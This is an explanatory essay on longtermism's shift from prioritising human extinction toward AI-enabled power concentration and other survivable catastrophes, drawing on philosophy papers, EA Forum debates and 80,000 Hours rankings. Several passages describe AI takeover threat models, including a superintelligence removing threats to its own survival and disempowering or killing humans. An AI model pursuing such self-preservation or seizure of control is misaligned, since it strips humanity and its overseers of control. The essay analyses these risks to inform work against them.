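# Why longtermists turned from human extinction toward power concentration and other catastrophes people would survive

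## What is longtermism, and why did it put human extinction first?

Longtermists hold that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time. For about two decades, they put most of their practical effort into preventing human extinction. By 2026, many gave equal or greater weight to catastrophes that people would survive. The chief example is a very small group using artificial intelligence (AI) to take lasting control of everyone else.

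Longtermism grew out of academic moral philosophy, much of it from Oxford. Its standard statement is *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), by the Oxford philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill. They describe longtermism as a particular concern with ensuring that the far future goes well, then defend the stronger thesis that nothing about what we do now matters more than its effect on the far future. The far future, as they define it, starts roughly a century after the decision. They confine the thesis to the most important decisions, such as which career to choose or how a society should spend unrestricted funds. In those decisions, they argue, any option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the near term. For most of the paper, they measure good by expected value, which is the sum of each possible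 result's value multiplied by its probability.

Human extinction is the death of every human, for example from an engineered virus. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the wider category of existential catastrophe, which includes extinction and any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research group Forethought, gives an example in which humanity survives. An AI system takes power away from humanity and creates a nearly worthless future, but keeps the species alive, much as humans conserve giant pandas.

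The end of the human species need not be an existential catastrophe, either. Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) uses "humanity" to mean any intelligent life that originates on Earth, so descendants who had changed too much to belong to *Homo sapiens* could still carry on whatever matters. Humanity in this sense would be extinct only if no intelligent successors remained, human or otherwise. Philosophers still disagree about how to define existential catastrophe. Greaves's *Concepts of existential catastrophe* surveys four broad approaches, the first of which ties it to a form of human extinction.

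Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans at nearly all mental work, and superintelligence is AI that far surpasses them. Alignment means making AI systems reliably pursue the goals their developers or users intend. A bad enough alignment failure could lead to an AI takeover, in which AI systems with goals of their own gain control that humans cannot reverse. Greaves and MacAskill describe a typical case in which a superintelligent system gathers resources and removes threats to its own survival, because both help it achieve its goals, whatever they are. The system eventually eliminates people or permanently suppresses them.

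Extreme power concentration differs from an AI takeover because humans are in control. A very small group of people gains unchecked power over everyone else, in this case with the help of AI. Greaves and MacAskill give the example of an authoritarian country that builds superintelligence first, with a good lead. Its leader then uses an AI police force to prevent rebellions and an AI army to rule out a coup. Such a ruler might well want a large population of followers, so this is a catastrophe that people would survive. An AI takeover is harder to classify because it might or might not kill everyone.

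### Parfit's three outcomes

The case for putting extinction first begins with a thought experiment that Derek Parfit, another Oxford philosopher, published in 1984 near the end of *Reasons and Persons*. Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills 100%. Each outcome is worse than the one before, and he asked which difference is greater. Parfit thought most people would choose the difference between peace and the 99% war. That answer fits the number of deaths, since in a population of eight billion the 99% war kills 7.92 billion people and the 100% war kills 80 million more. Parfit held that the difference between the two wars is "very much greater".

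His reason was that extinction would also prevent all the lives that would otherwise have followed. Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation is only a few thousand years old. Survivors of a war that killed 99% of people could rebuild, and their descendants would in time outnumber the dead many times over. Bostrom, who quotes the passage at length, puts the loss from extinction at 10¹⁶ lives, or ten thousand trillion, assuming a billion people could live sustainably on Earth for a billion years, with lifespans of about a century.

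The comparison assumes that the survivors recover. If the 80 million never regained an industrial civilisation, most of the future would be lost after the 99% war too, and the gap that struck Parfit would shrink. So on this argument, extinction is much worse than the 99% war mainly because humanity would lose its future.

The argument also assumes that the lives of people who do not yet exist, and may never exist, count. Bostrom openly adopts this assumption as a simplification, but it is contestable. On person-affecting views, the interests of "extra" people, those who will exist only if we make certain choices, count for less or for nothing. Someone with a strict view of this kind can still think extinction terrible for everyone it kills, but has little reason to agree with Parfit about the second step. Nick Beckstead's doctoral dissertation at Rutgers University, *On the Overwhelming Importance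 of Shaping the Far Future* (2013), devotes a chapter to these views. Beckstead concedes that they capture some strong intuitions about individual cases, such as whether a couple has any reason to have a happy child. He rejects them largely because of what they imply about extinction, which will not persuade a reader who finds those implications acceptable.

### Astronomical waste and the Maxipok rule

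Humanity's future could be far larger than a billion years on Earth if people settled other stars. In his 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste", Bostrom estimated how many potential lives are lost by delaying that settlement. He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the cluster of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, has about 10¹³ stars, and that advanced technology could draw 10⁴² computer operations per second from each. If a human mind needs 10¹⁷ operations per second, the supercluster could run 10³⁸ minds at once. If each mind lived for a century, every century of delay would lose 10³⁸ potential lives, or about 10²⁹ per second. For readers who doubt that a computer could host a mind, Bostrom also calculated the loss with ten billion biological humans around each star. That would mean 10²³ people at once, and around 10¹⁴ potential lives lost per second of delay.

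Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed, though this seems at first to be an argument for hurrying. A simple model shows why. Suppose the settled future lasts *T* years at a steady level of value. A delay of *d* years loses a fraction *d*/*T* of the total, while lowering the risk of existential catastrophe by one percentage point gains one hundredth of it. The two balance when *d* is a hundredth of *T*. Galaxies last for billions of years, so, as Bostrom claimed, one percentage point less existential risk is worth a delay of over ten million years. Nobody could realistically speed up or slow down settlement by more than a few decades. For a utilitarian who simply adds up welfare, reducing existential risk therefore becomes "priority number one, two, three and four," as the 2003 paper puts it in a line quoted by *Beyond Existential Risk*.

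Beckstead makes the same comparison without relying on the supercluster. If civilisation can expect to last ten billion years, lowering the chance of its destruction by one in a million adds 10,000 expected years. People today could plausibly speed up technological and moral progress by a few decades at most.

This reasoning leads to Maxipok, a rule of thumb that Bostrom stated in 2002 and repeated in 2013. The rule is to make an "OK outcome" as likely as possible, where an OK outcome is any that avoids existential catastrophe. He offered it as an aid to setting priorities for people acting out of impersonal concern for humankind, and said that it had no absolute validity. Still, it is hard for any ordinary benefit to outweigh the expected value of reducing existential risk. Even counting only the 10¹⁶ lives possible on Earth, with no space settlement or digital minds, cutting existential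 risk by a millionth of one percentage point (a probability of 10⁻⁸) has the expected value of a hundred million lives.

Under maxipok, a global tyranny that could never fall fails to be an OK outcome, just as human extinction does. Longtermists therefore needed a further reason to spend most of their effort preventing extinction, and the one they gave most often was that extinction is permanent.

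### Why extinction came first in practice

An action today matters to the far future only if its effects last, and most effects seem to fade or become impossible to predict. Greaves and MacAskill call this worry the washing-out hypothesis. They accept that it holds for many decisions, but describe conditions under which it would fail. They define a persistent state as a set of ways the world could be that, once entered, the world can be expected to stay in for an extremely long time. If two persistent states differ greatly in value, the world has not yet entered either, and people alive today can change the odds of entering one rather than the other, the effects of doing so will not wash out.

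Extinction is the clearest example of a persistent state, because humanity would almost certainly not evolve a second time. Greaves and MacAskill call humanity's non-existence "a persistent state par excellence". They consider its existence a persistent state too, because they expect it to last a very long time. This is less certain, since humanity could be saved from extinction this decade and die out in the next, in which case the effects of the rescue would fade like those of any other action. Many longtermists now also deny that extinction is the only outcome that would be permanent.

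Greaves later took a more sceptical view in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* (2023), written with the philosopher Christian Tarsney. They write that trying to steer the far future has "a strong air of intractability". They make an exception for extinction and other existential catastrophes, because each has a clear mechanism for lock-in, meaning that civilisation enters a state it is extremely unlikely ever to leave. Most other ways of improving the distant future depend on much more speculative chains of cause and effect.

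From this they conclude that the usual argument for longtermism supports only a "minimal" version, in which philanthropists, some policymakers and talented people choosing careers should direct significantly more resources to the risks from a few dangerous technologies. The shift might amount to less than 2% of world output. They leave open whether a more expansive longtermism is also true, but they warn that if direct work on those risks is the only thing that reliably helps, talk of "longtermism" risks lending credit to a large collection of hopeless projects. This is a fair warning to anyone who wants to widen the agenda, though it weakens the case for preventing a permanent dictatorship less than the case for, say, better schools. Such a dictatorship would be an existential catastrophe by the definition they use, provided it were bad enough and really could not end.

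Another reason to focus on extinction was that people could sometimes estimate the cost of preventing it. NASA's Spaceguard Survey, which began in 1996, had cost $71 million by 2012 and had tracked over 90% of near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre across. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that every $100 spent on it lowered the risk of extinction by at least 5 × 10⁻¹⁶. On their main estimate of the expected number of future lives, 10²⁴, that $100 did as much good as saving 500 million people. On their most cautious estimate, 10¹⁴, the figure drops to 0.05, which is still twice what $100 achieves when spent on bednets against malaria. Several of the inputs are guesses, including a 1% chance that the impact of an asteroid ten kilometres wide would cause human extinction, but nobody has a comparable calculation for a change in a civilisation's values.

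Beckstead said he discussed existential risk so much partly because it is easy to understand. He also thought reducing it was potentially the most attractive way to shape the far future, because doing so requires very little knowledge of what that future holds and because markets, governments and philanthropists have weak incentives to do it. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher whose book on the subject reached a wide readership, similarly called extinction "the most striking and most graspable form of existential risk" in an interview with the Los Angeles Review of Books. Being easy to grasp makes extinction a good place to start when explaining the idea, but it doesn't show whether extinction is the largest part of the problem.

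### The outcomes that people would survive

From its first paper, the framework included permanent tyranny and other futures in which people survive but achieve little of value, so the change by 2026 was one of emphasis. In 2002, Bostrom sorted existential risks into four kinds. In a "bang", a sudden disaster drives intelligent life from Earth extinct. In a "crunch", human life continues but never develops into a far more capable "posthuman" civilisation. In a "shriek", a posthuman civilisation arises but achieves only a narrow part of what was possible and desirable. In a "whimper", a posthuman civilisation arises but gradually and irrevocably loses the things we value.

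All four kinds of catastrophe were permanent, unlike ordinary disasters. Bostrom wrote that a Nazi-style regime lasting ten years would be "endurable", since humanity could recover. A regime that never ended would rule out that recovery. One of the shrieks closely resembles the fear that longtermists came to prioritize two decades later. In it, a small group of people controls the first superintelligence and selects its goals, the machine becomes powerful enough to take over the world, and everything afterwards reflects the idiosyncratic values of its owners or designers.

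Bostrom judged that shrieks had substantial probability and should be taken seriously in strategic planning. He thought crunches were much less likely than bangs. Bangs still received the most attention in his paper, which lists eleven of them, five crunches, four shrieks and three whimpers, counting the catch-all entries for unforeseen risks.

In 2013, Bostrom gave the four classes more sober names and complained that most discussion had dealt only with extinction, although the other classes were "of comparable seriousness". His classification depends on more than how many humans survive. In one example, machines replace biological humans, flourish and grow rich, but have no conscious experience. Although every human is dead, Bostrom classifies this as "flawed realization" because an intelligent civilisation from Earth still exists but nobody is there to enjoy it.

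*The Precipice* (Ord, 2020), which brought these ideas to general readers, reduced the classes to extinction, "unrecoverable collapse" and "unrecoverable dystopia". In an unrecoverable dystopia, civilisation is intact but stuck in a terrible form with little or no value. The three schemes correspond roughly as follows.

| What happens | Bostrom, 2002 | Bostrom, 2013 | Ord, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
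| Intelligent life from Earth dies out early | Bang | Human extinction | Extinction |
| People live on but never reach, or never regain, advanced technology | Crunch | Permanent stagnation | Unrecoverable collapse |
| An advanced civilisation arises but achieves little of the value it could have | Shriek | Flawed realization | Unrecoverable dystopia |
| A promising advanced civilisation goes permanently to ruin | Whimper | Flawed realization (the short-lived kind) or subsequent ruination | No separate class |

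The categories in the two schemes don't always match. For instance, a world government that permanently halts technological progress counts as a crunch in the 2002 scheme, but it would also fit Ord's description of a dystopia.

Ord also estimated the chance that each main risk would cause an existential catastrophe within the following hundred years. He put AI not aligned with human values at 1 in 10, engineered pandemics at 1 in 30, nuclear war and climate change at 1 in 1,000 each, and naturally arising pandemics at 1 in 10,000. His total for all sources was 1 in 6. AlterNet (2020) reported that total as a very rough figure, along with Ord's remark that humanity spends less on preventing such a catastrophe than on ice cream.

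Ord's estimates are one person's careful judgement from 2020, made before the release of any of the AI systems that most people have since used. Each estimate covers all three of his classes of catastrophe, though people often repeat them as estimates of extinction alone. The 1 in 10 for AI therefore includes worlds in which machines rule and people survive, and the figure doesn't show how he would have split the risk between those worlds and worlds with no people. Ord did not list people seizing power with the help of well-aligned AI as a separate entry among the main risks, although his definition of dystopia plainly covers what they might build.

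All of these schemes require the loss to be drastic, and Beckstead saw no good reason for that restriction. He describes the world's trajectory as a collection of graphs that track things that matter, such as wealth, happiness or the state of science, over time. A trajectory change is a lasting shift in those lines. Preventing an existential catastrophe is an extreme example, but there are smaller ones. The men who drafted the United States Constitution could easily have written a different document, and the one they wrote has shaped government ever since, partly because it is so hard to amend. Teaching the next generation slightly better moral values might also have a lasting effect, possibly without changing the odds of catastrophe at all.

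Beckstead therefore held that Maxipok does not follow from Bostrom's argument for it. Bostrom showed that lowering existential risk does more good than short-term benefits or faster progress, but he did not compare it with other trajectory changes, such as a shift in social norms that makes the whole future a hundredth or a millionth better. Averting an existential catastrophe would do more good than such a shift, but the shift might be much easier to bring about. Under Beckstead's revised rule, producing good trajectory changes and avoiding bad ones matters most.

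It seems logically right that a bigger problem is not always the better one to work on, but in practice this gave longtermists little to act on in 2013, as Beckstead more or less acknowledged. Hardly anyone can predict which small changes will last (no one could have foreseen the long influence of Jesus's life, he notes), so he suggested broad measures such as better education and better political institutions. For extinction risks, longtermists could list specific threats and responses, and they continued to give these risks most of their attention.

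By 2021 longtermists had moved further from their focus on extinction than the usual picture of longtermism suggests. Greaves and MacAskill's paper from that year has one section on extinction and another on the choice between persistent states in which people or other sentient beings continue to exist. The second section covers AI and two dangers it poses, AI takeover and authoritarian entrenchment. Greaves and MacAskill argue that either could leave a superintelligence in charge. It could copy itself as easily as we copy software and would never age, so whatever goals it had would last as long as civilisation did.

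Greaves and MacAskill's largest figures also come from AI. They assume at least a 0.1% chance, over the coming century, of an AI-driven catastrophe as bad as extinction or worse, and suppose that $1 billion of well-aimed spending would prevent 1% of that risk. This lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.001 percentage points. On their most cautious estimate of future lives, each $100 spent this way does as much good as saving 100 people. The same amount saves the equivalent of 0.02 lives if spent on pandemic preparation and 0.00003 if spent on finding the remaining large asteroids, both less than the 0.025 for bednets. Greaves and MacAskill admit that they have no hard quantitative evidence for the AI figures, and they treat asteroid detection as the case with the firmest science. The AI figures also date from a time when the field received far less money. Even so, the largest benefits in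 the leading academic defence of strong longtermism already came from preventing AI catastrophes, which it distinguished from extinction.

MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the most widely read book on longtermism, has a chapter on value lock-in. This is an event that causes a single set of values to persist for an extremely long time. MacAskill thought AGI was the most likely cause. Rulers have always died, and their successors have had their own ideas, but a regime that handed its goals to AI systems could avoid both problems. The book treats improving civilisation's values as a task alongside ensuring its survival.

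The newer paper *Beyond Existential Risk* keeps Bostrom's definition of existential risk and works within strong longtermism, but it rejects Maxipok. It argues that many actions could improve the long-term future without making an existential catastrophe less likely. Beckstead raised the core of this objection in 2013.

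## Has the focus of longtermists moved, and how far?

Longtermists discuss power concentration much more than they did a few years ago, and one influential ranking now places it second among the world's problems. People and money have moved far less. Nobody seems to have tracked longtermists' priorities from year to year, so the evidence consists of personal impressions, two flawed polls and the published decisions of a few organisations.

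Michelle Hutchinson's *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* (2026), posted on the EA Forum on 19 May, set off much of the discussion. The forum is a discussion site for effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money. Many longtermists belong to the movement. Hutchinson recalled that a decade earlier, people who cared about the universe trillions of years from now very often worked on preventing events that would kill everyone. It seemed to her that they now focused much more often on dangers they didn't expect to cause extinction, such as extreme power concentration.

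Hutchinson gave no figures. The change puzzled her, partly because she had found little written about why longtermists should make it. Another user, Charlie Guthmann, replied with a list of older posts that questioned the focus on extinction, so the doubts are not new. Toby Tremlett, who curates posts for the forum, had also noticed the change and was a little confused by it.

### A change of mind or a change of label?

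Some replies suggested how Hutchinson's impression could be accurate even if few people had changed their minds. Jordan Arel suggested that when the community began to talk about "x-risk" (existential risk) instead of longtermism, the people who cared most about extinction stopped calling themselves longtermists. Those who cared about the quality of the future had more reason to keep the name. Suppose 100 people call themselves longtermists and 70 of them put extinction first. If 40 of those 70 drop the label, only half of the remaining 60 put extinction first, even though nobody has changed their priorities.

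Arel called this idea speculative. It is hard to say how many people dropped the longtermist label. One commenter rarely met anyone who still identified as a longtermist, but Hutchinson's experience was quite different, and she felt more comfortable calling herself a longtermist than an effective altruist.

Tristan Katz raised the related possibility that Hutchinson might be confusing longtermists with everyone who works on AI safety. Katz thought that most people who worried about AI when the concern was still unusual were longtermists, but that it has since become mainstream and attracted people with other motives. Hutchinson answered that she meant people who had identified as longtermists for years and had changed what they worked on. If she is right about them, neither new arrivals nor a change of label can explain the whole shift, though her evidence is limited to people she knows.

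How much longtermists discuss a risk is also a poor guide to how important they think it is. Rafael Ruiz guessed that highly engaged effective altruists feel the main arguments about existential risk have already been made. People tend to write about what is new, and a longtermist who still gives extinction top priority may have little new to say about it.

Tobias Häberli agreed that priorities had shifted over the previous two years, but he said effective altruists had been unusually focused on extinction two or three years before Hutchinson's post. A decade ago, by his account, they talked more about positive visions of the long-term future. Hutchinson had not noticed this earlier trend. If Häberli is right, part of the shift she saw was a return from a recent peak in the focus on extinction.

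His dates fit a remark by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) says that worry about AI risk peaked in 2023–2024 and complains that some of the least sensible voices became prominent then. This supports the dates only loosely, because he was describing the public debate, not longtermists in particular, and plainly disliked its tone. The older literature also supports Häberli to some extent, since it included permanent tyranny from the start.

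### Two polls

MacAskill replied to Hutchinson with some evidence that she was right. In February 2026 he had surveyed people at a meeting called the Existential Security Summit, asking them how they would prioritize nine areas if they were assigning a highly capable person who could work productively on anything. He combined their rankings with a Borda count, which gives an area points for its place in each person's ranking and adds them up.

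| Rank | Area |
|---|---|
| 1 | AI-enabled concentration of human power |
| 2 | Misaligned, power-seeking AI |
| 3 (tie) | AI's effects on knowledge, coordination and decision-making |
| 3 (tie) | Governance after AGI |
| 5 | Biorisk |
| 6 | The character of AI systems |
| 7 | The wellbeing and rights of AI systems |
| 8 | Acausal trade (cooperation between agents who cannot affect one another) |
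| 9 | Space governance |

Only 16 people answered. MacAskill attached "massive caveats" to the results because the sample was so small and those who chose to respond were probably not typical even of people at the summit. He is one of the main advocates of looking beyond extinction, so he had little reason to exaggerate the survey's weaknesses.

The result is still striking, mostly because of where biorisk ranked. Biorisk is the danger from pandemics, especially engineered ones, and of the nine areas it comes closest to human extinction in the ordinary sense. Two decades ago, it would have been odd for a group worried about existential security to rank it below the governance of a world with AGI. However, the question was about where to send one more person, and the answer depends on how many people already work in each area. Someone who thought an AI takeover several times more likely than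 a human one could still have ranked power concentration first because so few people work on it. A single survey also can't show whether priorities have moved. That would require answers to the same question from a similar group in, say, 2016.

A larger group had voted on a similar question a year earlier, during the EA Forum's *Existential Choices Debate Week* of 17–23 March 2025. Users marked how far they agreed that effort spent on "reducing the chance of our extinction" does more good, on the margin, than effort spent on "increasing the value of futures where we survive". Around a hundred people explained their positions in Tremlett's *Discussion Thread* (2025).

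The statement had three footnotes. Tremlett explained in the first that "on the margin" referred to the next talented person or funder with no prior preference, and in the third that the work on better futures had to use some means other than preventing extinction. The second footnote, which caused the trouble, defined "our" and "we" as intelligent life that originates on Earth, which is close to the wide sense in which Bostrom used "humanity" in 2013. Under this definition, it would not be extinction if AI systems killed every human being and then built a civilisation of their own.

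MacAskill pointed out in a note called *Clarifying “Extinction”* that the footnote, read literally, moves most work on AI safety to the other side of the debate. Someone who believes that nothing matters more than stopping a superintelligence from killing everyone would still have to vote for "increasing the value of futures where we survive". MacAskill therefore expected few people who properly understood the debate statement to agree with it.

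Many voters probably did not read it his way. William Kiely wrote that the footnote "completely changes the meaning of the statement", ignored it, and voted in fairly strong agreement. Owen Cotton-Barratt accepted the footnote and voted against the statement because he saw AI risk as almost entirely about what kind of future follows. Another user then asked whether he had mixed up the two ends of the scale. In response to Kiely, Tremlett considered changing the definition so that a takeover by AI systems without consciousness or moral worth would count as extinction. Cotton-Barratt objected that voters would then have to settle what is morally valuable before they could know what the question meant.

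The forum's weekly round-up, *Best of*, shows the final vote as a picture, without totals. Even exact totals would combine answers to at least two different questions. They would also combine longtermists' votes with those of people who care only about reducing suffering and people who see no value in adding happy lives to the world. Commenters disagreed, and many who favoured work on extinction did so because they doubted that anyone could reliably improve the far future by other means.

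### The 80,000 Hours ranking

Organisations leave a better record of changes in focus than polls do. 80,000 Hours, which advises people on using their careers to tackle the world's most pressing problems, publishes a ranked list of those problems. In *Updates to our list of the world’s most pressing problems* (2025), it explained that AI had topped the list since 2016, but that its article on AI had mainly dealt with systems whose goals conflict with human interests.

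80,000 Hours first published a separate article on power concentration in April 2025. The original version, *AI-enabled power grabs*, was short and labelled "exploratory". It drew largely on *AI-Enabled Coups*, a paper by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar about how a small group could use AI to seize power. In June, 80,000 Hours put this problem near the top of its list and removed "risks of stable totalitarianism", a similar problem it had listed as an emerging challenge. The organisation had already worried about permanent dictatorship, but it now ranked that worry higher and tied it more closely to AI. The new article also covered small groups that might gain dangerous control without building a traditional totalitarian state.

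The June announcement was fairly tentative. Because so few people were working on power grabs, 80,000 Hours thought it might be even more important for readers to consider this problem than AI takeover. It also thought the problem might prove less pressing once more people had studied it.

In October 2025 80,000 Hours replaced the article with a much longer and broader one, *Extreme power concentration*, written by Hadshar. Besides deliberate seizures of power, it covers the risk that economic changes make a few people overwhelmingly rich and that most people lose the ability to understand what is happening. The organisation now rates the problem "highest priority" but still ranks AI takeover first. It advises most readers to keep power concentration in mind for now rather than work on it directly, since the field is young and badly executed plans could backfire.

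In *Our list of the most pressing world problems*, 80,000 Hours ranks power-seeking AI first, extreme power concentration second and engineered pandemics third. Small Wars Journal (2026) reprinted the list in the same order in January. Power-seeking AI has kept first place, but extreme power concentration, which people would survive, now ranks above catastrophic pandemics, which could kill everyone and have been among the organization's top issues since 2016.

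A problem's place on this list is only a rough guide to its priority. 80,000 Hours stopped publishing numerical scores because the calculations did not drive its views and made the results look more precise than they were, according to a reply in the forum discussion *Should 80,000 Hours be more transparent about how they rank*. The organisation is "pretty sure" that the current order is wrong in some ways. In April 2025 it decided to concentrate on helping the world through the arrival of AGI, and stopped actively investigating unrelated problems. People who think mainly about AI will naturally list more of the ways it could go wrong.

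80,000 Hours has changed its priorities before. Benjamin Todd recounts in *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem* that the organization began with global health and was recommending work on pandemics before COVID-19 and on AI risk before ChatGPT.

80,000 Hours covered AI-enabled power grabs more after the new ranking. By July 2026, it had tagged 14 items on its site with that topic, 11 of them podcast episodes released since October 2025. It had tagged 16 items with power-seeking AI and 44 with engineered pandemics. These counts are rough, because the interview with Davidson that the first version of the article recommended lacks the power-grab tag.

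### How many separate sources are there?

80,000 Hours and Forethought overlap, so they don't count as two groups that reached the same view independently. Hadshar is a researcher at Forethought, as 80,000 Hours mentioned when it interviewed her about the article. The first version of the article relied on a paper she had helped write, and 80,000 Hours names Forethought among the organisations whose research and advice it draws on. A small number of people are therefore behind much of the visible change.

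Forethought has been the main source of research on the subject. Its *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, on the range of problems that very fast AI progress could bring, is dated 11 March 2025 in the EA Forum's list of posts for the debate week. *AI-Enabled Coups* followed that spring, then the essay series *Better Futures*, and in 2026 *Beyond Existential Risk*, the paper that rejects Maxipok. Arel thought MacAskill and Forethought had done more than anyone else to draw attention to these ideas. Forethought also runs a form for people who want to help reduce extreme power concentration. Hadshar promoted the form in *New 80k problem profile*, her forum post about the article.

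In that post, Hadshar described her article as one of the few accounts of the risk as a whole and warned readers not to treat it as a consensus view. People who work on the problem disagree about whether to fear heads of AI companies or heads of state, and about whether the danger is rule by one person or by several thousand. Some of them see no meaningful difference between power concentration and AI takeover, since people lose control of the future either way. That makes it harder to measure any shift from one to the other.

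A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, a major funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, replied to Hadshar's post that the risk seemed equal to or greater than that of AI takeover, and wondered whether the community's historical focus on misalignment had held up. The grantmaker hoped that ten times as many people would be doing useful work on the problem by 2027. This was one employee's opinion in a comment, but the grantmaker also invited applications for career-change funding from people with plans. Coefficient Giving is also one of the organisations that advise 80,000 Hours.

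### Interest from AI companies

Concern about power concentration has spread to people whose reasons have little to do with longtermism. In September 2026 OpenAI launched a blog for its new Strategic Futures team, a small group studying how free societies should change to accommodate very powerful AI. Dean Ball, who leads the team, wrote in the launch post that it was founded on the idea that concentration of power is the largest and most serious category of AI risk in the long run. He added that the views were his own, not OpenAI's.

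Ball's argument starts from individual freedom and the founders of the United States. Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and taxpayers, and he fears that AI could let them do without all three. He also acknowledges other dangers, including AI systems that escape human control. His argument doesn't depend on how many people might live in the next billion years. His post is good evidence that the worry has spread, but it doesn't show that any longtermist has shifted focus away from extinction.

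Amodei opens his essay with the broader concern that AI will soon give humanity almost unimaginable power, and that our social and political systems may not be mature enough to handle it. A small group taking control would be one of many ways those systems could fail.

### Where the people and money are

The shift that forum discussions suggest has mostly not yet appeared in the number of people working on each problem. In his reply to Hutchinson, MacAskill estimated that the EA and AI safety communities still give AI safety 10 to 100 times as much money and labour, adjusted for quality, as they give AI-enabled power concentration. He therefore sees the recent interest in power concentration partly as a correction to a badly unbalanced ratio.

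MacAskill did not explain how he reached his estimate, but it is consistent with headcounts from 80,000 Hours. In *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)*, the organisation estimates that around 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control. It knows of "a few dozen" who work on AI-enabled power concentration, and fewer still who do so full time. If a few dozen means 30 to 60, about 17 to 33 people work on alignment and control for each person working on power concentration. These are rough counts by people who move in the same circles as MacAskill, so they only weakly support his estimate.

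The size of the gap also depends on who is counted. As 80,000 Hours acknowledges, many people in governments, courts, universities and civil society already try to stop anyone from gaining too much power. The totals exclude them because they don't focus on AI, though some of their work would presumably help.

Spending is harder to compare, because neither MacAskill nor 80,000 Hours gives a figure for power concentration. 80,000 Hours estimates that the world spends $1–2 billion a year on preventing engineered pandemics, and the few dozen people working on power concentration can hardly be spending close to that. New projects to prevent extinction are also still starting. When Häberli replied to Hutchinson, his organisation, Pivotal, had just announced its first fellowship in "frontier biodefense", which he described as more singularly focused on avoiding extinction than most projects in AI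 safety.

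## Would an AI takeover end the long-term future?

Häberli's contrast between biodefence and AI safety depends on what each disaster would leave behind. Many longtermists think misaligned AI is by far the most likely cause of human extinction, as Hutchinson noted in her post, but AI systems that killed everyone would still be running, with power stations, factories and goals of their own, and would probably go on to settle other stars. A virus that killed everyone would leave Earth with no technological civilisation.

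In a reply to Hutchinson on 20 May 2026, MacAskill wrote that AI spreads to the stars in "essentially all worlds where AI disempowers humanity". He concluded that AI safety is about "who we want to guide the future", because there will be a long-term future whether or not AI takes over. If he is right, most AI risk is not the kind of extinction risk that first led longtermists to put preventing extinction ahead of everything else.

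In his note for the debate week a year earlier, MacAskill distinguished "total extinction", the loss of all intelligent life from Earth, from "human extinction", the loss of the whole human lineage, including descendant species and people whose minds run on computers. He also posted the note in Tremlett's *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), a written discussion on the EA Forum. Bostrom's enormous figures for lost lives apply to a future in which nobody uses the stars. After a takeover, AI systems would be using them, and the results could be good or bad.

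| Outcome | Do humans survive? | Does anything from Earth reach the stars? | Who decides what happens there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pandemic kills everyone | No | Only if intelligent life evolves again, or AI systems can already run without people | Nobody, or whatever comes next |
| An AI takeover kills everyone | No | Almost certainly | AI systems |
| An AI takeover spares humans | Yes, without power | Almost certainly | AI systems |
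| A few people rule permanently | Yes | Probably, if the rulers want it | The rulers |

Whether a takeover would spare them matters enormously to people alive today, but AI systems would control the galaxies either way. A takeover that spares humans closely resembles a permanent dictatorship, since in both cases most people live on with no say over the future. Anyone who accepts this comparison has good reason to weigh AI takeover against rule by a few people rather than group it with pandemics.

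"Almost certainly" depends on the AI systems wanting to expand. More matter and energy would help with nearly any goal, but an AI could dislike change or have no interest in growth. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, written for the AI safety research group Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt argues that if several AI systems hold power and only some want rapid expansion, it will happen unless the others coordinate or fight to stop it. A single dominant system that preferred not to expand would be an exception.

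### How likely is total extinction?

In his May 2026 comment, MacAskill put the probability of an event by 2100 that "prevents Earth-originating life from ever spreading to the stars" at "<1%", and the probability of one that "meaningfully affects the long-term value of Earth-originating civilisation" at ">50%". He accepted that people can foresee few of the long-run effects of their actions. This makes an event with a predictable effect on long-term value less likely, but he still thought such an event was more likely than one that prevents life from spreading to the stars.

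In March 2025 he had given a higher probability, 1% to 5%, prefaced with "idk" (I don't know), of passing a "point of no return" this century. By this he meant that a disaster kills humans and most other mammals, no species capable of technology ever evolves again, and all life on Earth dies out within about a billion years. Both estimates are for nearly the same event, and he didn't explain why the later one was lower. Both come from quick forum comments, so the difference may not reflect a change of mind.

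Fin Moorhouse, who wrote *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* with MacAskill, gave a lower figure at the Tremlett symposium. He thought the extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life this century was "(much) less than 1% likely". He struggled to imagine an AI catastrophe that left "only charred ruins" and no surviving AI, and he thought other causes, such as asteroids, were unlikely too. He pointed out that such a low probability limits how much good anyone can do by reducing it.

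The gap between under 1% and over 50% means less than it seems to, because the two events differ in size. Total extinction would eliminate all of the future's value, so a 1% chance of it reduces the future's expected value by 1%. A 50% chance of an event that makes the future a thousandth worse reduces it by only 0.05%, or by 5% if the event makes the future a tenth worse. MacAskill's comparison therefore supports work on the quality of the future only if the events he has in mind are fairly large and people can do something about them.

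Other forum users questioned the low estimates. Jari asked MacAskill whether he had allowed for mirror life, meaning organisms built from mirror-image molecules, which immune systems might fail to recognise. Jari also mentioned that technologies invented over the next 75 years might make the world much easier to destroy. In Tremlett's discussion thread for the debate week, Cotton-Barratt named future war as the main threat to all intelligent life from Earth. A pandemic could cause total extinction only if it came before AI systems could maintain themselves without people, but a large enough war might destroy the machines as well.

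### Would intelligent life evolve again?

Even a pandemic that killed every human might not end the long-term future. It would probably leave most other species alive, on a planet that should stay habitable for a very long time. MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that another species capable of technology would evolve afterwards, though he wouldn't put the chance above 90%. His example is a civilisation of "*Gorilla sapiens*".

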